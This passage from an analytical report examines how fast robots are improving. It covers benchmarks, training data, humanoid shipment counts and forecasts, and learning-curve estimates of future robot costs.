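### The lack of a trend like METR's

METR calculates its time horizons from one kind of test, given to many models over several years. No comparable series exists for robots that handle objects. When METR compared domains in 2025, it included only one physical activity, Tesla's self-driving, and listed the robotics benchmark RLBench as something to examine later. Tesla's performance doubled about every 20 months, far more slowly than software horizons did.

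Raising reliability from 99% to 99.9% means cutting failures tenfold, or halving them 3.3 times. If failures halved every 20 months, that would take five and a half years. At the recent 3.6-month pace for software, it would take one year. Driving may be a poor guide to folding shirts or assembling furniture, so neither figure is a forecast.

The companies' own results can't fill the gap. Generalist measured GEN-1's 99% after an hour of robot data for each task and GEN-1.5's 59% after a single demonstration, so the lower figure doesn't mean that GEN-1.5 is worse. The company also reports that GEN-1.5 kept getting better at predicting the next movement through more than eight months of training. That is a trend, but nobody has shown how far the prediction error must fall before a robot can cook dinner. Physical Intelligence says its models can do tasks lasting over ten minutes since it gave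 them a memory. Estimating a time horizon from that would require measuring how success falls as tasks get longer, over a broad range of tasks.

Shared leaderboards have other problems. In RoboArena, volunteers at different sites run pairs of models on the same kind of robot arm and compare them. The resulting ranking would stay the same if every model improved equally. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, an essay by a former Meta researcher, reports that some teams tried to game RoboArena by volunteering as judges and leaving some of their assigned comparisons unfinished.

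The essay finds no clear leader across three leaderboards. π0.5 was still second on one of them, a simulated test called RoboLab-120, after newer models had joined. Old language models rarely stay near the top for so long. The essay's explanation is that π0.5 learned from tens of thousands of hours of good robot data, which many newer competitors don't have. Slower progress in robotics might also explain the difference. Companies also keep some of their best models off public leaderboards.

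Simulated tests are cheaper to repeat, but scores on them approach the maximum, as they do on other benchmarks. *Pelican-Unify 1.0* (2026) reports 93.5% on RoboTwin, a set of 50 two-armed tasks, and a perfect score on 15 of them. A useful series of yearly results would need hundreds of physical tasks in places the developers have never seen, the times people take to do the same tasks, and outside testers to repeat everything. That would cost far more than a software test because someone has to buy the robots and put every object back after each attempt.

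### Data and touch

Optimists think more data from several sources will solve most of the remaining problems. In *The One Nine Thesis*, Rintamaki predicted that by the end of 2026 robots could handle objects at human speed with 90% reliability on general tasks in the real world. None of the results above comes close to showing this for unfamiliar tasks. Two well-known roboticists have also argued that robots lack something that scaling won't quickly provide.

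Ken Goldberg of the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *Science Robotics* in 2025 that robotics has a "100,000-year data gap". A person would need about that long to read the text used to train a large language model, and far less robot data exists. At 24 hours a day, 100,000 years is 876 million hours, about 1,750 times as much data as Generalist had in April. To close the gap, the company would have to double its data nearly 11 times, which would take about five and a half years if the data doubled every six months and about 11 years if it doubled annually.

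The comparison is rough because an hour of reading and an hour of movement contain quite different information. Nobody knows whether robots need as many hours as a language model, and most of a language model's text has nothing to do with any one task. GEN-1.5's results suggest that a robot trained on half a million hours or more of data can learn a simple new skill from very little extra data. This is evidence against a strong version of Goldberg's argument, in which robots can't generalise at all until the gap closes, but it doesn't show that the same amount of data is enough for long tasks or 99.9% reliability.

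Companies can also look for substitutes for robot data. *PhysBrain* (2025) trained a model on first-person videos of people. It succeeded in 67.4% of trials on a simulated test, nearly the same as a rival model trained on large amounts of robot data (67.6%). However, a comparison using the same design, which better isolated the effect of the videos, found that they raised success on another test only from 47.8% to 49.75%.

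Synthetic data have helped with new actions too, but unevenly. NVIDIA gave a robot model 50 artificially generated examples of each of eight new actions. The model succeeded 47% of the time on average, with rates of 90% for pressing a button, 55% for pouring water and 15% for moving a computer mouse. Generalist used no simulated data in GEN-1.5's main training, though the finished model could copy some demonstrations given in a simulator.

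Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots useful sooner, then learning from the data they collect at work. 100,000 robots working 20 hours a day would take about 14 months to collect 876 million hours of data. Much of that data would repeat the same few movements, so robots could learn less from it than from the same number of hours of varied work. Still, the data gap could shrink much faster once robots are useful enough for companies to buy them in large numbers.

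Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, argued in a 2025 essay that humanoid robots won't become dexterous by watching people. Human hands contain thousands of touch sensors, and people constantly use them to adjust their grip. A video of someone buttoning a shirt records how the fingers move but not the forces the person feels. Brooks concludes that more video can't replace the missing touch data.

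π0.7's results count against the broadest form of this claim. Its inputs are images, words and joint positions, yet it can make espresso, peel vegetables and fold laundry. Wrist cameras can apparently show much of what a person would feel, such as a cloth slipping or a lid starting to turn. GEN-1.5 is less clear evidence because it also uses "other sensor" inputs, which Generalist does not specify.

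But most of these robots have simple two-fingered grippers, and Brooks's claim concerns hands that can do what human hands do. In *Embodied Interpretability*, the tasks π0.5 failed at included fitting one object closely into or onto another, where small position errors matter and the contact is partly hidden. Physical Intelligence's robot could turn a key without force sensors, but it was about five times slower than a person, and nobody showed it working with other locks. These results fit Brooks's argument fairly well, although poor vision or too little training could cause the same failures. Training the same robot on the same tasks with and without touch sensors would help separate these explanations. If touch made little difference even with pegs and unfamiliar keys, Brooks would probably be wrong about the main obstacle.

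### Planning and contact

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether robots are improving at a pace similar to AI's enormous gains in language and mathematics. Researchers working with Anthropic connected general language models to robots, mostly in simulation. Scores depended heavily on how much of the movement the language model had to control.

When language models had to choose each movement of a simulated arm, the best one, Claude Mythos Preview, finished 5.5% of kitchen tasks, and several finished none. They did much better when they could give high-level commands to a separate model that had already learned to move the robot. Gains between generations of language models were also steadiest with this setup. The specialised robot model still did better overall on its own than with a language model directing it, but the strongest language models could help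 it with tasks it couldn't do alone.

Language helps robots plan because people have written down many plans. A model can learn the order of steps from a recipe or manual, such as opening a jar before pouring from it. Text rarely describes how hard to squeeze a particular jar, or how to adjust the grip when the lid suddenly gives. Mathematics has the further advantage that a computer can check millions of answers quickly, while a robot has to wait for each object to fall, slide or break.

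The language models were also too slow to control a legged robot in real time. Berman and colleagues estimate that this requires about 83 decisions a second. The models managed 0.2 to 0.4, so the researchers paused the simulator while the models worked. In the arm tests, the researchers also supplied force readings from the gripper, but most attempts still failed. Touch data alone evidently aren't enough for a model that has never learned what such readings mean.

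Better language models may add little even to planning if small ones are already adequate. *PhysBrain 1.5* (2026) reports that the DeepCybo Team's 8-billion-parameter model performed on par with GPT-6 Astra across 28 tests of understanding physical scenes. *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026), from the think tank FAI, similarly argues that robotics depends only weakly on progress in the leading models, because smaller ones can already interpret commands well enough and robotics companies mainly scale up their own models and data.

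The air fryer task is a partial exception. With step-by-step guidance, π0.7 could make most of the necessary movements, so better planning would have helped a lot. After people had coached the robot several times, Physical Intelligence trained its planning part to give the instructions, and the robot then did much better without a coach. Robots could improve quickly at tasks like this as language models get better at breaking a job into steps a robot can already do.

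Progress in AI coding might also indirectly help robots handle physical contact. Berman and colleagues gave language models four hours to write training programs for simulated walking robots, and newer Claude models generally produced better controllers than older ones. An AI that writes such programs well could speed up robotics without controlling robots directly. It would still need to test the controllers on real robots, because friction, wear and soft materials can behave differently than in simulation.

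The case for a direct link would be much stronger if a new general model, with no extra robot training, could finish most of the kitchen tasks that Mythos Preview almost always failed. Another good test would be to replace only the language model, keeping the robot, its low-level controller and its data the same. If the robot then got better at fitting unfamiliar pegs and keys, and not just at choosing the next step, better language models would be improving how it handles objects as well as how it plans.

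## Counts of robots in use

Laboratory tests show what robots can do, but mass robotics depends on how many robots are in use and how much work they do. Trade bodies and market-research firms regularly publish counts, nearly all of them of robots sold or installed. Almost nobody publishes the hours robots work.

### Industrial and service robots

The longest series comes from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association. It defines an industrial robot as a reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator that moves along at least three axes, usually a robot arm. The IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, up from 542,000 in 2024, and that about 5 million are now in use. China installed 59% of the new ones. The IFR expects 806,000 installations in 2029, which implies growth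 of less than 8% a year.

The world has 152 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, according to *New World Robotics Data by International Federation of Robotics reveal* (2026). The number in use grew 9% in 2025, which added about 13 robots per 10,000 employees. If each robot did the work of three people (a made-up figure), the robots added that year would take over about 0.4% of factory work. Even if the number in use kept growing by 9% a year, robots would need nearly 20 years to take over another fifth of today's factory work. Also, most physical work happens outside factories.

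South Korea leads the world with 1,066 robots per 10,000 employees, but its annual installations have stayed at around 31,000 since 2019. Conventional robots may stop being worth buying once they have taken over the most repetitive jobs, although one country with large car and electronics industries is limited evidence. To do a large share of physical work soon, robots will probably have to be much more adaptable than most of the 5 million now in use.

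Service robots work mainly outside factory production. The IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* counts almost 250,000 sold for professional use in 2025, nearly half of them for transport and logistics. This figure covers 238 suppliers, and the IFR does not scale it up to the whole industry. Because the sample changes every year, some of the 24% growth may reflect changes in which companies were included.

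Households bought another 34.2 million robots. In their Epoch AI report *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) point out that most wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners. A count that gives a vacuum cleaner the same weight as a welding robot is a poor measure of how much work robots do.

### Why counts of humanoids differ

Humanoids get the most attention because a roughly human-shaped robot could in principle use the tools, stairs and workbenches that people already have. Published counts of humanoids differ by a factor of about two, even for the same period.

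| Who counted | Period | Humanoids | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFR | 2025 | About 7,000 | Full-size robots sold for industrial and professional use |
| Omdia | 2025 | Over 13,000 | Shipments |
| Counterpoint Research | 2025 | 16,000 | Installations |
| Smart Analytics Global | First half of 2026 | 19,100 | Shipments |
| Counterpoint Research | First half of 2026 | Over 22,000 | Shipments |
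| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance (China) | First half of 2026 | Over 30,000 | Chinese makers only |
| A second Chinese industry body | First half of 2026 | Over 40,000 | Chinese makers only |

Fortune (2026) reports Omdia's count, and Robotics and Automation News (2026) reports Counterpoint's for 2025. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives the counts from Smart Analytics and the Alliance. World Journal's *全球人形機器人 中包辦97%產量 研究報告：前5強都中企* (2026) gives the highest count.

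The IFR uses the narrowest definition of a humanoid. According to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*, the robot must look human-like and operate autonomously in places designed for people, but it doesn't need legs. The IFR excludes consumer and military humanoids, and its figure of 7,000 includes only those taller than 140 cm.

The height limit alone could explain most of the gap between 7,000 and 16,000. The research firm IDC found that only 1,300 of the 5,200 humanoids that AgiBot, a Shanghai start-up, shipped in 2025 were full-size, CGTN (2026) reports. The best-selling humanoid of its main rival, Unitree, is the G1, which is about 1.3 metres tall. Counterpoint credits Unitree with 27% of the 2025 total, or about 4,300 robots. Without these and AgiBot's 3,900 smaller ones, Counterpoint's count would fall to about 7,800. (Unitree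 also sells some larger models, so the true remainder is somewhat higher.)

The counts for 2026 differ partly because outsiders have to estimate each company's sales. Smart Analytics estimates 8,400 humanoids for AgiBot and 5,900 for Unitree (TechNode, 2026), while Counterpoint estimates 9,700 and over 7,000. These differences account for about 2,400 of the 2,900-robot gap between the two firms' totals. The Chinese industry bodies may include small or cheap models that the research firms leave out, and they have an interest in making the industry look large.

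The growth rate is less disputed. Both research firms found that shipments in the first half of 2026 were almost four times those of a year earlier. Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 shipments in the third quarter and more than 38,000 in the first nine months of the year, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). If the fourth quarter only matches the third, shipments in 2026 will be about 3.4 times those of 2025, a doubling time of about seven months.

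### What the humanoids do

Most humanoids sold so far don't do work that people would otherwise do. Counterpoint Research finds that shows, research and data production accounted for more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026. Another 19% went to guiding visitors or helping customers in shops, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing. Manufacturing and warehousing together received about 4,000 robots worldwide.

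In data production, people typically steer robots through tasks to record demonstrations for training robot models. These robots don't replace workers, but the recordings may help later robots do so. Annual sales of 10,000 robots for data production could therefore matter more for mass robotics than annual sales of 10,000 to theme parks.

Other published figures seem to contradict Counterpoint's. TechNode reports that industrial and commercial uses accounted for more than 70% of shipments in the same six months. Both could be right if "commercial" includes many robots that perform in shows or collect data for companies. The IFR, too, describes its 7,000 humanoids as intended for uses "beyond R&D and entertainment", but its secretary general, Susanne Bieller, told Reuters that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 went to research institutions or to companies that use them to generate training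 data. Both statements can be true because a maker may sell a laboratory a robot intended for factory work.

The third quarter's growth came mostly from robots that deal with the public. AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots in the Chimelong theme parks by the end of the year. The robot maker UBTECH shipped about 3,200 humanoids in the quarter, compared with roughly 1,000 in the first half of the year. The increase came partly from a new lifelike series for reception desks and exhibitions, which shows that a single product for greeting visitors can noticeably change the world total.

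Robots from Galbot, another Chinese company, do more demanding work in pharmacies run with the delivery company Meituan. ITHome reports that this project has moved from a trial to everyday operation. Having to find the right product all day exposes failures that would not show up in a short demonstration.

The use of these robots in factories and warehouses is mostly still at the proof-of-concept stage. AgiBot's robots load machines and help with assembly at a few electronics and car-parts companies. Bieller says carmakers have "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots in their plants". UBTECH now plans to ship 5,000 of its industrial Walker S robots in 2026. If it meets that target and the robots go to factories at 20 per site, they would supply 250 sites, and trials would be much more common than they are now. Counterpoint expects clearer growth in logistics, electronics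 and car parts in the first half of 2027.

#### Hours, output and supervision

The amount of human work a group of robots replaces is roughly

hours run × speed relative to a person − human hours spent steering, helping and repairing the robots.

Robot sales figures don't measure how much human labor the robots save. Suppose ten robots each run 16 hours a day at half human speed, with three people supervising them during each of two eight-hour shifts. The robots do 80 hours' worth of human work a day, but supervision takes 48 hours, so they save 32 hours of labor. With five supervisors per shift, the same ten robots would save no labor, because supervision would also take 80 hours.

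Robot makers rarely publish all three numbers. The American company Figure gave one of the more detailed accounts in late 2025, though it was reporting on its own product. It said its humanoids at a BMW plant in South Carolina had run for more than 1,250 hours over about 11 months and loaded more than 90,000 metal parts. Even if a single robot did all this, it worked about two-thirds of the hours of a full-time employee. It loaded about 72 parts an hour, but comparing that with a person's work would require knowing an employee's pace at the same station and how much time Figure's engineers spent there.

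The IFR says most current uses of humanoids are specialised and often need someone to operate the robot remotely. Remote operation can be useful, for instance when the work is dangerous or the operator lives somewhere with much lower wages. But a robot that needs one full-time operator doesn't reduce the amount of human work. The IFR also mentions high training and maintenance costs, and finds no strong business case yet, especially in industry.

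### Forecasts for 2030

It isn't always clear whether a forecast is for the robots sold in one year or for all robots sold up to then.

| Forecaster | 2026 | Later | One year or running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 60,000 | 500,000 by 2030 | Probably one year |
| Bank of America | 90,000 | 1.2 million by 2030 | Unclear |
| Omdia | No figure | Over 1 million by the early 2030s, for "advanced robots" | One year |
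| Counterpoint Research | Over 50,000 | Over 100,000 by 2027 | One year for 2026, running total for 2027 |
| Denain and Rivière, naive extrapolation | No figure | About 75 million in 2031 | Running total |

Bank of America's forecast of 1.2 million robots could mean shipments in 2030 alone or the total for 2026 to 2030. If it means 2030 alone, yearly shipments would have to grow 13-fold from 2026. If it means the total, they would have to reach only about 460,000 in 2030, and the forecast would be roughly in line with Smart Analytics's.

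Denain and Rivière get their figure of 75 million humanoids by extending a trend, and they do not offer it as a prediction. They estimate that humanoid production doubled every six months between 2022 and 2025, but they call this trend "probably anomalous". Yearly production started from almost nothing, and most buyers wanted humanoids for research or publicity. The 75 million must be a running total, because they write of "a world with" that many humanoids and their figures for other robots are also too large to be annual. For example, they give 312 million drones, but 16 million a year in 2025, doubling every 33 months, grows to only about 73 million a year in 2031. For humanoids, the difference between annual and total figures is small, because when production quadruples every year, three-quarters of all the robots ever made come from the latest year.

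Most of the disagreement comes down to the assumed doubling time. Starting from 16,000 humanoids in 2025, yearly production in 2030 would be

- about 16 million if it doubles every six months,
- about 1.6 million if it doubles every nine months,
- about 500,000 if it doubles every 12 months.

If we start instead from each forecaster's own figure for 2026, Smart Analytics's forecast implies a doubling time of about 16 months, and Bank of America's implies about 13 months if its 2030 figure is annual. Both forecasters therefore assume that growth will soon slow to roughly half its present pace. This is reasonable if humanoids stay about as useful as they are now, since there are a limited number of theme parks and robotics laboratories to buy them. But if robots learn to do most manual jobs cheaply, demand will be almost unlimited and these forecasts will be far too low. The sales trend can't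 show when robots will become that capable, so forecasters have to supply that date themselves.

#### The supply of parts

Denain and Rivière also estimate how many humanoids manufacturers could build if demand were not a limit. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement a joint needs. If every suitable reducer made today went into humanoids, there would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly ten times the number shipped in 2026. Cameras and batteries are plentiful by comparison.

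They then suppose that robots suddenly become very useful at the end of 2027. Allowing for the time it takes to build factories, they think industry could clearly be producing 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. The naive trend of 16 million in 2030 is therefore at or beyond the limit of what they think industry could build, even with unlimited demand. Their estimates leave out robots that help build robots, which a later section covers.

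#### Early forecasts against results

Forecasts for 2026 seem to have missed in both directions. Morgan Stanley expected sales of around 28,000 humanoids in China, according to Fortune. That looks too low, because Counterpoint counted 38,000 worldwide by September and almost all shipments are currently in China. Bank of America's forecast of 90,000 looks too high, because Counterpoint's count would reach only about 54,000 for the year if the fourth quarter matches the third. In January, Gizmochina (2026) reported Counterpoint's forecast that more than 100,000 humanoids would be installed by 2027. Adding the 16,000 from 2025 to perhaps 54,000 in 2026 gives 70,000, so the total should pass 100,000 around the middle of 2027 at the latest quarterly rate, and sooner if shipments keep growing.

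In the same forecast, Counterpoint predicted that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would take 72% of new robots by 2027. In the first half of 2026, manufacturing and warehousing took 18%. Counterpoint may have been about right on the number of robots but much too optimistic about how many would do industrial work, which is the work that matters for mass robotics.

#### From sales to a share of physical work

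If two billion people do physical work and each humanoid does as much as one of them, 400 million humanoids would be needed to do a fifth of that work. The world would have about 2.4 million by the end of 2030 if Bank of America's 1.2 million is an annual figure and growth is steady. Those could do about 0.1% of the work, and the 75 million from the naive extrapolation could do less than 4%.

The naive trend would reach 400 million in early 2033. If production doubled every 12 months from 2025, reaching that number would take until about 2039, when yearly output would be around 200 million, more than twice the world's current output of motor vehicles. A modest change in the doubling time therefore moves the date by six years, and neither date accounts for whether the robots can do the work. Fewer robots would be needed if they worked 20 hours a day and as fast as people. Robot arms and wheeled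 robots might also do much of the work, which a count of humanoids would miss.

### The example of driverless cars

Driverless cars took much longer to go from a convincing demonstration to wide use than forecasts of rapid sales assume. In 2005 a driverless car from Stanford University won a 132-mile desert race. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009, and in 2015 one of its cars carried a blind man through Austin, Texas, with nobody else inside. Waymo opened a driverless service to the general public in the Phoenix area in October 2020. By late 2025 it had about 2,500 cars, and it reported roughly 15 million rides that year, more than three times as many as in 2024.

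Ten years after the Austin ride, Waymo's fleet made up about one in 100,000 vehicles registered in the United States. A car that drives well almost all the time still needs a person at the wheel, so engineers spent most of those years on rare situations, such as an unusual junction or a police officer directing traffic. Use grew quickly once the cars no longer needed a driver, so slow growth in one decade doesn't mean growth will be slow in the next.

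Humanoid robots could in some ways spread faster than driverless cars. A brief error by a driverless car can kill someone, and companies have needed permission to operate on public roads. A factory can put a robot behind a fence, where a dropped part costs a few cents, so companies can start making money from robots while they are still fairly unreliable. AI also improves faster now than it did in 2015, although the 20-month doubling time that METR found for Tesla's self-driving suggests that software trends carry over poorly to physical tasks.

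In other ways, humanoids have further to go than driverless cars did. Waymo could add sensors and computers to cars that factories already made in large numbers. According to Taralej's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят*, Elon Musk has said that Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, will be among the company's hardest products to mass-produce because nearly all its parts are new and have no supply chain. Driving is also a single job with written rules and marked roads, while physical work includes thousands of jobs, many of which may need their own training data. Driverless cars are a good reason to expect years between an impressive robot video and wide use, but we can't use them to predict whether it will be three years or fifteen.

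### State support and import restrictions

Government policy can change robot sales without any change in what robots can do. Fortune reports that Chinese makers have massive state support under the country's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, so some of the growth in shipments may reflect public money more than the robots' usefulness. Taralej reports that Chinese regulators are trying to slow humanoid makers' rush to go public, which could make it harder for weaker companies to raise money.

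In July 2026 the United States restricted imports of Chinese humanoids, with little visible effect on world shipments. Chinese companies made more than 97% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of the year but sold almost all of them in China. World shipments from July to September were well above the quarterly average for the first half.

American buyers have few alternatives to Chinese humanoids. Figure and Tesla each shipped a few hundred humanoids or fewer in 2025, according to Omdia. If Chinese humanoids become useful first, the restrictions could delay the use of humanoids in the United States until American makers catch up, so mass robotics might arrive years apart in the two countries. Restrictions on parts could have a wider effect than restrictions on finished robots, because many suppliers are in the same Chinese manufacturing clusters as the robot assemblers. American makers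 that use these suppliers would have to find or build others, even if their own robots worked well.

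## Production costs and learning curves

Firms will buy robots by the million only if the machines cost less than the people who now do the work. Forecasters often estimate future robot prices with Wright's law, under which the cost of making one unit falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number made so far doubles. Theodore Wright found this pattern in aeroplane production in 1936.

If one unit costs *C*₀ when cumulative output is *Q*₀, its cost at a later output *Q* is

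*C* = *C*₀ · (*Q*/*Q*₀)^(−*b*).

Each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*). *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) defines the learning rate as the fraction of the cost that disappears with each doubling, 1 − 2^(−*b*). A learning rate of 20% corresponds to a *b* of about 0.32.

At a 20% learning rate, ten doublings of cumulative production would cut the cost of a humanoid to 11% of its starting level, so a $30,000 robot would cost about $3,200. At a 10% rate, the cost would fall only to 35%, or about $10,500. Ten doublings would multiply the total number built by 1,024, so if makers had built about 20,000 humanoids by the end of 2025, they would have to bring the total to about 20 million.

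Cost falls to a tenth of its starting level after 10.3 doublings of cumulative production at a 20% learning rate, and after 21.9 doublings at 10%. Starting from 20,000 robots, 21.9 doublings would bring the total to 76 billion, or about nine for every person alive. A forecaster who is unsure whether the learning rate is 10% or 20% therefore can't tell whether humanoids could ever become that cheap.

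### How well past costs predicted later ones

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six such formulas on 62 technologies. They fitted each formula to the data up to a past year, then compared its forecasts with what happened afterwards. Wright's law did best, closely followed by a general version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year however much companies produce.

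The two laws perform alike because the output of most of these products grew exponentially. Cost then falls steadily with time and with output, and the data can't show which of the two matters. Causation may also run the other way, since a product that gets cheaper sells more. A government that buys a million robots to bring the price down will therefore succeed only if extra output lowers cost.

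Forecast errors grow quickly with time. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030, they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The expected error grows from a factor of two in 2020 to a factor of about five in 2030.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, explain this growth with a simple model in which cost follows a trend plus random yearly shocks. The average squared error of a forecast, measured in logarithms, is proportional to

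*τ* + *τ*²/*m*,

where *τ* is the number of years ahead and *m* is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The term *τ* comes from new shocks that pile up, and *τ*²/*m* comes from getting the slope wrong. With five yearly changes, a typical ten-year error is five times a typical one-year error. Solar modules had 33 years of data, for which the formula gives 13 at ten years. Humanoids have about four, for which it gives 35, so their squared error would be 2.7 times as large even if their costs were no more volatile.

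*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers tested this model on about 6,000 forecasts for 50 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, and that the actual errors were about as large as predicted. A forecaster can therefore give a range of future costs that reflects the real uncertainty, though the range may be too wide to be much use.

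The record applies to products that were already getting cheaper. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly. Way and colleagues write that the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant. The tests therefore give good reason to expect a long fall in cost to continue, but much less reason to expect a new product's cost to fall at all.

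Learning rates vary widely, even among products that get cheaper. The exponents in the table come from Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, who studied 51 products, mostly taken from published learning curves.

| Product | Exponent *b* | Learning rate | Cost left after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM (computer memory) | 0.680 | 38% | 0.9% |
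| Solar modules | 0.380 | 23% | 7% |
| Beer | 0.235 | 15% | 20% |
| Primary aluminium | 0.206 | 13% | 24% |
| Wind turbines | 0.071 | 5% | 61% |

Cost can fall slowly despite a high learning rate if output grows slowly. Milk has an exponent of 2.6, which implies a learning rate of 83%, but its output grew by less than 1% a year and would take about a century to double. Its cost therefore fell by only 2% a year.

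#### Solar modules and nuclear power

Solar modules are the best-known success. A watt of capacity cost $256 in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) and $0.82 in 2013. Experts badly underestimated how long the decline would continue. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but costs fell by 15% a year. Over the decade, costs fell by 80%, compared with 23% at the average projected rate. Many of the models had a built-in minimum cost, and real costs repeatedly fell below it.

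Nuclear power began at about the same time. Its output grew roughly as fast in the 1970s as solar output has recently, but the cost of nuclear electricity in the United States generally rose, by a factor of two or three. Farmer and Lafond report that for several decades experts' forecasts of that cost were too low by about a factor of three. Humanoids are probably more like solar modules than nuclear plants, because both humanoids and modules are mass-produced to one design, while each nuclear plant is built on its own site. But this is an analogy, and the cost history of humanoids is too short to test it.

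### Orders and dates

In their tests, Lafond and colleagues assumed that future output was known, so the tests show that Wright's law predicts cost well at a given output. Predicting when a cost will be reached also requires a forecast of how many units people will order.

Ten doublings take five years if humanoid output doubles every six months, as it did from 2022 to 2025. They take about ten years if it doubles annually, and about 13 if it doubles every 16 months, as one of the market forecasts in the previous section implies. Even with a fixed learning rate of 20%, the date of a $3,200 robot therefore varies by about eight years depending on the growth rate.

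Orders can also slow down suddenly. Unitree went public in August 2026 and had to publish its accounts. Its revenue more than quadrupled in 2025, to 1.70 billion yuan ($252 million), mainly because of humanoids, according to ChinaTalk's *Unitree Goes Public* (2026). In the first half of 2026, revenue was only 48.5% higher than a year earlier, according to Global Times' *Unitree set for STAR Market listing on August 19* (2026). At that rate revenue doubles every 21 months, compared with less than every six months in 2025. Revenue may understate the growth in orders, because Unitree may have sold more robots at lower prices.

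Unitree blamed weaker demand and stronger competition for its slower growth in the first quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *China's humanoid robots are moving faster* (2026). The Standard's *What is Unitree and why are China's humanoid robot makers racing* (2026) reports that Unitree described large-scale commercial adoption as uncertain in its prospectus. Trade policy is another risk, since Unitree earned 44% of its main revenue abroad in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026).

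### What humanoids cost now

Unitree launched its G1 humanoid in 2024 at prices from $16,000, and its R1 in 2025 from $5,900. The R1 is a smaller, lighter and simpler machine, so the two prices don't belong on the same learning curve. At a 20% learning rate, a price fall of that size for a single product would take about four and a half doublings of cumulative production.

Unitree's accounts give a rough upper limit on the average price customers pay for its humanoids. The company shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, and its total revenue came to at most $46,000 for each one. For the first half of 2026, the two research firms' estimates of 5,900 and 7,000 humanoids give limits of about $29,000 and $24,000. The true averages are lower because Unitree also sells many four-legged robots. The limit fell by 37 to 47% within a year, which fits falling prices but could also come from a shift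 towards smaller models.

Other makers seem to charge more. The investment firm CLSA, cited by Hindustan Times, values the world market for humanoids at about $2 billion in 2026 and forecasts $69 billion by 2030. If companies ship roughly 54,000 humanoids this year, the average price is about $37,000. At that price, $69 billion would buy 1.9 million robots in 2030. At half that price, it would buy 3.7 million, which is more than the 1.5 to 3 million a year that Denain and Rivière think industry could clearly build by then, even with unlimited demand.

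Four-legged robots, which reached the market earlier, are a closer precedent than solar modules. Denain and Rivière report that Chinese makers sell them for over 90% less than the American pioneer Boston Dynamics, and that the cheapest costs about $1,600. These prices are encouraging for buyers, but they are for different machines from different companies.

Prices can also fall without learning. Unitree's profit in 2025 was 16% of revenue, or 35% without one-off items. A price war could therefore lower its prices considerably even if its robots cost as much to make as before. In the first quarter of 2026, its profit fell by 55%, which the company attributed to competition and higher spending on research.

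#### Parts that are already cheap

Wright's law may also overstate how much costs will fall for a machine built from common parts. Batteries have already gone through most of their production doublings in phones and cars. If 20 million humanoids each carried a two-kilowatt-hour battery, together they would need about 2% of one year's current battery production, far too little to lower battery prices. Precision gears have plenty of room for learning, because at six planetary gear units per robot, 20 million humanoids would need 120 million units, or 40 years of present output.

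Suppose half the cost of a humanoid is in parts whose price humanoid sales can't affect, and the other half falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production. After ten doublings, the robot costs 55% of its original price, compared with 11% if the whole cost fell at that rate. Better hands would raise the cost. Denain and Rivière note that Tesla's Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and that such designs could triple the number of gears a robot needs.

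#### Cost per hour of work

A factory owner cares less about the price of a robot than about the cost of the work it does. Suppose a $20,000 robot runs 5,000 hours a year for three years at half human speed. It does 7,500 human hours of work, so its purchase price comes to $2.67 per human hour. If one supervisor earning $30 an hour looks after ten such robots, supervision adds $6 per human hour.

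In this example, ten doublings at a 20% learning rate lower the total only from $8.67 to $6.29, because the supervision cost stays the same. Doubling the robot's speed halves both the robot and supervision costs, bringing the total to $4.33. Better AI could therefore reduce the cost of robot labour more than cheaper robots would, at least until robots need very little supervision.

### What goods cost

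Cheap robot labour lowers the price of goods only by reducing the part of the price that pays for labour. The price of the $100 chair in the first section included $15 for labour at the chair factory, but it also covered much more labour in timber production, freight and retail.

Economists trace this labour with input-output tables, which list what each industry buys from every other. Suppose a factory spends 15 cents of every dollar it earns on pay and 60 cents on supplies, while each of its suppliers spends 25 cents on pay and 40 cents on supplies of its own. The suppliers' labour adds 0.60 × 0.25 = 15 cents, their suppliers' labour adds 6 cents, and so on, which makes 25 cents along the supply chain. With the factory's own 15 cents, labour comes to 40 cents of every dollar. With many industries, if the row *ℓ* holds each one's labour cost per dollar of output and the matrix *A* holds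 their purchases from each other, the total is

*ℓ* + *ℓA* + *ℓA*² + … = *ℓ*(*I* − *A*)^(−1).

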